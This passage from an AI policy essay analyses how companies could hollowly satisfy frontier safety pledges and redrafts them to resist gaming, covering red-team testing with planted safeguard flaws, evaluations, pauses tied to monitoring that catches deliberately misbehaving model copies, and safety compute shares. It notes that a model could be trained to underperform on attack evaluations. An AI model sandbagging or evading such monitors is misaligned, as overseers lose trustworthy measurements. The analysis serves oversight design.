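| Revision rule | Who can change the promise, and when | The company weakens it just before a miss |
| Consequence | What follows a miss | The company can ignore the promise |
| Expiry date | When the measure stops counting | An outdated test continues to reassure people |

The paired indicator is probably the least familiar field. Suppose a model gives every request a danger score and refuses those above a cut-off. At first it refuses 90 per cent of dangerous requests and 2 per cent of harmless ones. The company could raise the 90 to 99 just by lowering the cut-off. If the scores of both kinds of request follow bell curves of equal width, the model would then refuse about 16 per cent of harmless requests. A company that has to publish both numbers can improve them together only by making the model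 better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

If a commitment has an expiry date, the company can escape it by waiting. The commitment should therefore state what happens if there is no replacement by that date, and the consequence should be one the company wants to avoid.

### Paying someone to find the loopholes

Before publishing a promise, a company could pay an outsider to find ways of keeping it hollowly. The routine might work like this:

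1. The company writes a draft and estimates the cost of complying honestly.
2. The outsider looks for the cheapest way to satisfy the wording without reducing the danger.
3. An auditor decides whether each suggested route would work, and the company pays a fee for every one that would.
4. The company rewrites the draft to block the cheapest route, and the outsider tries again.
5. They stop when the cheapest remaining route costs almost as much as honest compliance, or when blocking it would cost more than it is worth. The company publishes the promise with a list of the routes that remain.

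When hollow compliance costs more, audits can deter it with a smaller expected penalty. In the earlier example, the expected penalty had to exceed 75. If the new wording raises the cost of hollow compliance from 25 to 80, the expected penalty only has to exceed 20.

Dean and Larsen similarly listed the ways a company could attack their own proposal for reporting how companies use computing power. They decided that their basic method was not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They then designed stronger auditing, which they think could limit the error to about 6 per cent. They also noticed that some of the most worrying attacks don't require lying, since a company may gradually move work into whichever category the limit doesn't cover.

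The company could pay an outsider for each loophole they find in the draft, since an outsider may see loopholes that the drafters miss. Paying this way also avoids the problem in Gujarat, where the auditors of polluting plants had a reason to report that all was well. The company could leave one known loophole in the draft to check that the outsider is searching carefully. If the outsider misses it, a short list of other loopholes is weak evidence that the draft has few.

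The four examples below apply the template and this routine to invented pledges. The numbers are illustrative, and all four new versions share these terms:

> An outside body will appoint our auditor and pay the fees from a fund that we fill a year in advance. We will give 60 days' public notice before changing a pledge, and we will not weaken one while we are testing a model or during a pause. After a change, we will report the old and new measures side by side for the next two models. If we miss a pledge, we will publish the miss and the reason within seven days. Each pledge expires on 31 December 2027. After that date we will not release a new flagship model until we have published a replacement and an outsider has searched it for loopholes.

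### "500 red-team hours"

The cheapest way to meet the commitment in name only is to run 500 copies of an AI model for an hour each, all sending requests that the company's chatbot already refuses. That might cost a few hundred dollars, while 500 hours of skilled human work at $300 an hour would cost $150,000. Some AI testers are very good, so it is better to measure what testers can find than to ban AI testers.

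> We claim that this model will not give an amateur usable help with a biological weapon. Before release, testers whom the auditor chooses will spend at least 500 hours attacking a copy of the final version, in at least five languages. The auditor will first hide 20 flaws in the copy's safeguards, and the testers must find at least 16. If they find fewer, or if they find a serious real flaw in the last 100 hours, we will fix what they found and begin another 500 hours. The auditor will then reword ten randomly chosen successful attacks and try them again to check that our fixes work. For 90 days after release we will pay $20,000 for each serious flaw that the testers missed. If we receive more than two such reports, we will double the hours for our next model.

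If skilled testers have a 90 per cent chance of finding each hidden flaw, they will find at least 16 about 96 per cent of the time. Testers who work at a tenth of that rate will find about four on average and will almost never reach 16. The company therefore gains little by hiring bad testers, and doing so would worsen the paired indicator, the reports after release.

The easiest way to meet the commitment in name only is now to use testers who have practised on the kinds of flaw that auditors usually plant. They could find 16 planted flaws and still miss the real ones. The auditor can make this harder by inventing new kinds, but real flaws may always differ from planted ones. The reports after release also come too late to protect the first users, and someone who wants a weapon may use a flaw rather than report it for the $20,000.

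### "20 evaluations before release"

The company can meet this pledge in an afternoon by running one multiple-choice quiz in 20 different wordings. If somebody objects, it can use 20 public quizzes that its last model already passed. Neither set of results could change its decision to release the model.

> We claim that this model will not enable someone without security training to break into a well-defended computer network. Before each release, an outside evaluator will test that claim with six evaluations, each with different tasks and at least 20 attempts per task. Thirty days beforehand, we will file with the auditor a limit for each evaluation, above which we would hold back the model. An evaluation counts only if our flagship model from two years earlier scores below the limit and the new model scores above it when given an expert's written hints. If the new model exceeds any limit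 without hints, we will not release it until the auditor confirms that our safeguards stop the attack. The evaluator will also compare the new model's scores for attacking software and for repairing it. If the gap is more than 10 points wider than for our previous model, the auditor will investigate before release. The auditor will repeat two of the six evaluations, chosen at random.

The rule about hints works like a control in a laboratory experiment. If even a model with expert help can't pass the limit, the test is probably too hard or faulty, and a low score means little. If a two-year-old model passes it, the test is too easy to tell dangerous models from harmless ones. Because an unchecked evaluation could have either problem, six that pass these checks are more useful than 20 unchecked ones.

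The comparison with repair work is the paired indicator. Customers pay for models that can repair software, so the company won't want to weaken that skill. If it trains the model to do badly only on attacks, the gap between the repair and attack scores will widen. Repeating two of the six evaluations, picked at random, gives a one in three chance of catching a single false result. If three results are false, the chance of catching at least one rises to 80 per cent.

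The company still chooses the limits. If expert hints raise the score to 95 per cent, it could set the limit at 94 and release a model that scores 90 without hints. Letting the evaluator set the limits would prevent this but lead to more arguments about them. All six evaluations could still miss a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

### "We will pause at capability X"

The company can keep this pledge by pausing for one afternoon. It may not need to pause at all, because if it never tests for X, it never has to announce that a model has reached X. The new version defines X as the ability to do AI research.

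> We claim that we will not use any model that can do a week of specialist AI research alone until we can reliably detect it misbehaving. Every 60 days, an outside evaluator will give our best internal model 40 secret research projects, each of which takes a specialist about a week. If it completes 15 or more, we will stop using it and any stronger model for research within 48 hours, and stop training stronger ones. We will do the same if our staff use AI for more than a quarter of their research projects without reviewing the work. The pause will last at least 30 days and will end only after the evaluator has secretly trained 20 copies of the model to misbehave and our monitoring has caught at least 18. The auditor will inspect our computer logs for ten randomly chosen days in each month of the pause. In an emergency, the auditor may let us use one named model for one stated purpose, and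 will announce this within a week.

The limit of 15 is a precaution. A model that can complete half of such projects would still score 14 or lower by luck about 4 per cent of the time. The drawback is that a model able to complete only 30 per cent would trigger the pause about 19 per cent of the time. A company that wanted fewer false alarms could pay for more projects.

The share of unreviewed work is the paired indicator. If the company makes its model do badly on the evaluator's projects but keeps relying on the model, that share will rise. The emergency exception comes from annawang's proposal for a waiting period, which would let an auditor release one version early to respond to a specific incident.

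The new text stops research use as well as training. Lifland warns that if a company delays only its training runs, it builds up a stock of unused improvements. These could cause a sudden jump in ability when training resumes, and a rival could steal them in the meantime.

The easiest remaining way around the pledge is to rent a rival's model and have it do the research. The company could add rented models to the pledge, but it would then also need to know which models its contractors use. A model could also become dangerous just after a test and work for almost 60 days before the next one. Pretraining loss might give an earlier warning. Kaplan describes it as useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that forecast leaves out what the model learns later.

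### "20 per cent of compute for safety"

If a company measures its commitment to safety research by counting chips, it can give the researchers its oldest ones. If a fifth of its chips are old and the rest are five times as fast, the old chips provide less than 5 per cent of its computing power. The company could spend even less by relabelling existing work as safety research, which costs almost nothing.

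*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition that should still work when companies try to get around it. Westover and Sheffield, like Dean and Larsen, would count doubtful cases as capability research. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does as capability work, partly because the company could then not use its remaining computing power to improve safety. They would move towards that definition if people could not agree on how to classify particular projects.

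> We claim that our research on controlling AI will not fall behind for lack of computing power. In each quarter of 2027, safety research will use at least 20 per cent of the computing power on all the machines we own or rent, up from 4 per cent in the last quarter of 2026. We will convert our chips' hours into hours on one standard chip and publish the conversion rates. Idle machines and filters on customers' requests do not count as safety research. Work that makes models both safer and more capable counts as capability research, and we will take the increase for safety from the capability share. The auditor will check our logs each quarter and draw 30 safety projects at random, in proportion to the computing power they use. Outside researchers must judge at least 24 of them worth doing. If we fall short on either measure, we will take the missing hours from capability research in the next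 quarter.

The outside researchers' verdict is the paired indicator, and it would get worse if the company filled its quota with pointless work. The company still has a 97 per cent chance of reaching 24 if a tenth of the work is pointless, but less than a 0.1 per cent chance if half of it is.

A company could still raise safety's share by shrinking the denominator. Suppose it uses 100 units of computing power, 16 of them for safety. If it moves 20 units of capability research to a partner's machines, its total falls to 80 and safety's share rises from 16 to 20 per cent, with no more safety work done. Dean and Larsen list the use of outside machines among the attacks that worry them most, and would require the company to state publicly that it isn't using them in this way. A company could then cheat only by lying, which is riskier but not impossible.

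Auditing errors also leave some room for hollow compliance. If Dean and Larsen's figure of 6 per cent refers to the company's total computing power, a reported share of 20 per cent could actually be 14. The pledge also still measures effort rather than results. Research often fails, so thirty sensible projects may not make any model safer.

### Caps or safety arguments

The pledges on computing power and on pausing reflect two sides of a dispute about what companies should fix in advance. Some people want simple limits that apply whatever a model can do, such as a cap on the computing power a company uses for capability research. Others want the company to argue for each model that the danger is low enough, and to stop if outsiders aren't convinced.

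The case for arguments is that they address the danger itself. A cap restricts harmless research as much as research that could end in disaster, and a company well within its cap could still build something dangerous. Existing policies also lean toward this approach. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), every policy in its original 2024 study used capability thresholds. Lifland quotes Amodei's proposal to let governments block both releases and internal training if the risk to the public is unacceptable, under a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

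In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against relying on safety cases. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to use their own judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and might treat some companies better than others. Westover thinks they would probably end up approving companies that carry on dangerously.

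Westover also argues that even if a company could always tell whether releasing a model would cause direct harm, that wouldn't be enough. Thieves could still steal its research and might build the same model without safeguards. A company that waits for a clear warning before slowing down also risks stopping too late. Slowing down now also gives other companies and countries better evidence that it is serious than promising to stop later.

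Both approaches can be gamed.

| | Cap on research computing power | Safety argument for each model |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders check | Computer logs | Evidence and reasoning |
| Cheapest hollow route | Move research outside the count | Resubmit a weak argument until someone accepts it |
| Failure without any cheating | The limit loosens as the company grows | Nobody thinks of the danger |

A cap set as a percentage of computing power allows more capability research as the total grows. Suppose a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capability research and accepts a cap of 15 per cent. If its total computing power triples every year, after two years the 15 per cent will be more than twice as much as the original 64 per cent. Better algorithms would let the company do even more with it. One of Westover's suggestions avoids this problem by fixing the cap at a tenth of what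 the company spent on computing power at the end of 2026.

A company may also get a bad safety argument accepted by resubmitting it to new reviewers. If each reviewer wrongly accepts a bad argument 20 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent reviewers accepts it is 67 per cent. Keeping the same reviewers and publishing every rejection would help, but not with a danger that both the company and the reviewers had overlooked.

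Caps seem harder to game at present, because an auditor can look for missing computers but not for missing ideas. Most of the people who make this argument belong to the AI Futures Project, which designed the cap, but Dean and Larsen admit they are not very confident in any particular detail of it. Westover also accepts that risk assessment is important. Westover thinks a competent team would ideally decide at every moment how much research was safe, but nobody could agree on such a system or turn it into law.

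A company can use more than one of these approaches. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap with a rule that only older or weaker models can help with research, because the cap slows research immediately and the rule has more lasting benefits. The company could also add a safety argument, as long as the argument can only make the rules stricter. A misleading argument would then give the company no extra freedom, while an honest one might reveal that the cap was too loose for a particular model.

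### Cost, rigidity, rivals and false precision

Detailed commitments cost money to meet. Testing and auditing under the first two pledges might cost $1 million per model, which is little for a company with billions in revenue but could ruin a start-up with ten employees. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants its proposed rules to cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A similar threshold would make sense for this template.

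The other two pledges require a company to give up much more. If a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capability research, raising its safety share from 4 to 20 per cent by drawing on that research would take away a quarter of the research's computing power. Better drafting can't make this sacrifice small, because a company that really slows down has to give something up. But the company can estimate the sacrifice before it signs and use the estimate to decide how much to promise.

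A detailed promise may also turn out to be wrong. Among the constant shares of computing power tested in Gan's model, a company that commits before it knows how well safety research works loses little, unless that research also makes models more capable. This exception is large, because much safety research does. The notice period, emergency exception and expiry date are meant to allow some flexibility without letting the company drop a promise just before breaking it. Similarly, Anthropic's proposed rules would have officials review at least once a year which developers the rules cover.

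A company that binds itself may lose ground to rivals that don't, but Amodei argues that good practices can spread through competition for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people have done so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice just to fit in. Mowshowitz also objects that when Anthropic races to be ahead so that other companies will copy it, those companies may copy the racing too.

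Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and four more joined later, but METR listed only twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. Rivals can copy the form of a policy more easily than its substance, so outside checks matter. Dean and Larsen argue that if auditors verify how a company uses its computing power, its competitors can trust that it has slowed down and may be more willing to do the same.

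Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If that is right, it is a good reply to the fear that American companies would lose to Chinese ones if they slowed down together. But that lead does little to protect an American company that slows down alone, because its closest rivals are also American.

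The last objection is that numbers such as "16 of 20" imply knowledge that nobody has. There is no evidence that a model becomes dangerous when it completes its fifteenth project. But a limit can be useful without marking the exact point where danger begins, just as a speed limit of 50 doesn't imply that 51 is deadly. The company has to choose some number so that outsiders can tell when it has broken its promise. It can avoid misleading them by publishing how it chose the number and how often the rule would give the wrong answer (4 and 19 per cent in the pledge to pause). It should also explain that finding 80 per cent of the hidden flaws doesn't show that the model is 80 per cent safe.
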